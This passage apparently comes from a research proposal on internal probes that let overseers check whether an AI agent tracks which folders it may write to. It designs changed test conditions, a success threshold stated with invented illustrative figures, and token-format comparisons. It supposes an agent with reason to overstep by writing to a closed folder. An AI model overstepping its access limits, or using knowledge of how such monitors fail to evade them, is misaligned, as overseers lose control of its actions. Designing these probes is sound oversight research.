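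The changed conditions should break every shortcut the researchers can think of. Sessions could be twice as long, use new group names, or describe the events in prose. As in Devbunova's design, each kind of wording should appear equally often with open and closed folders. Some tasks should require writing to a closed folder, because an overseer most needs the probe when the agent has a reason to overstep. The researchers would first apply the old probes unchanged, then fit a rotation or new probes, since the old ones may fail only because the coordinates have changed.

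Before training, they should also decide what counts as success. One reasonable rule would require the share of the gap under changed conditions to rise by at least 20 percentage points in all five pairs of models, while completed tasks fall by no more than two points. The invented figures would meet this rule if every pair matched the average.

The other two designs need small changes to the test. A report states the access rights, so the probe should target folders whose status has changed since the last report, and the reports should be several events apart to leave room for such changes. For large output units, the researchers should compare one token covering all eight folders with eight separate yes-or-no tokens, and place the probe just before the first output token. Both versions contain the same facts in the same place, so a difference in the probe's results would show the effect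 of having to give all eight answers at once.
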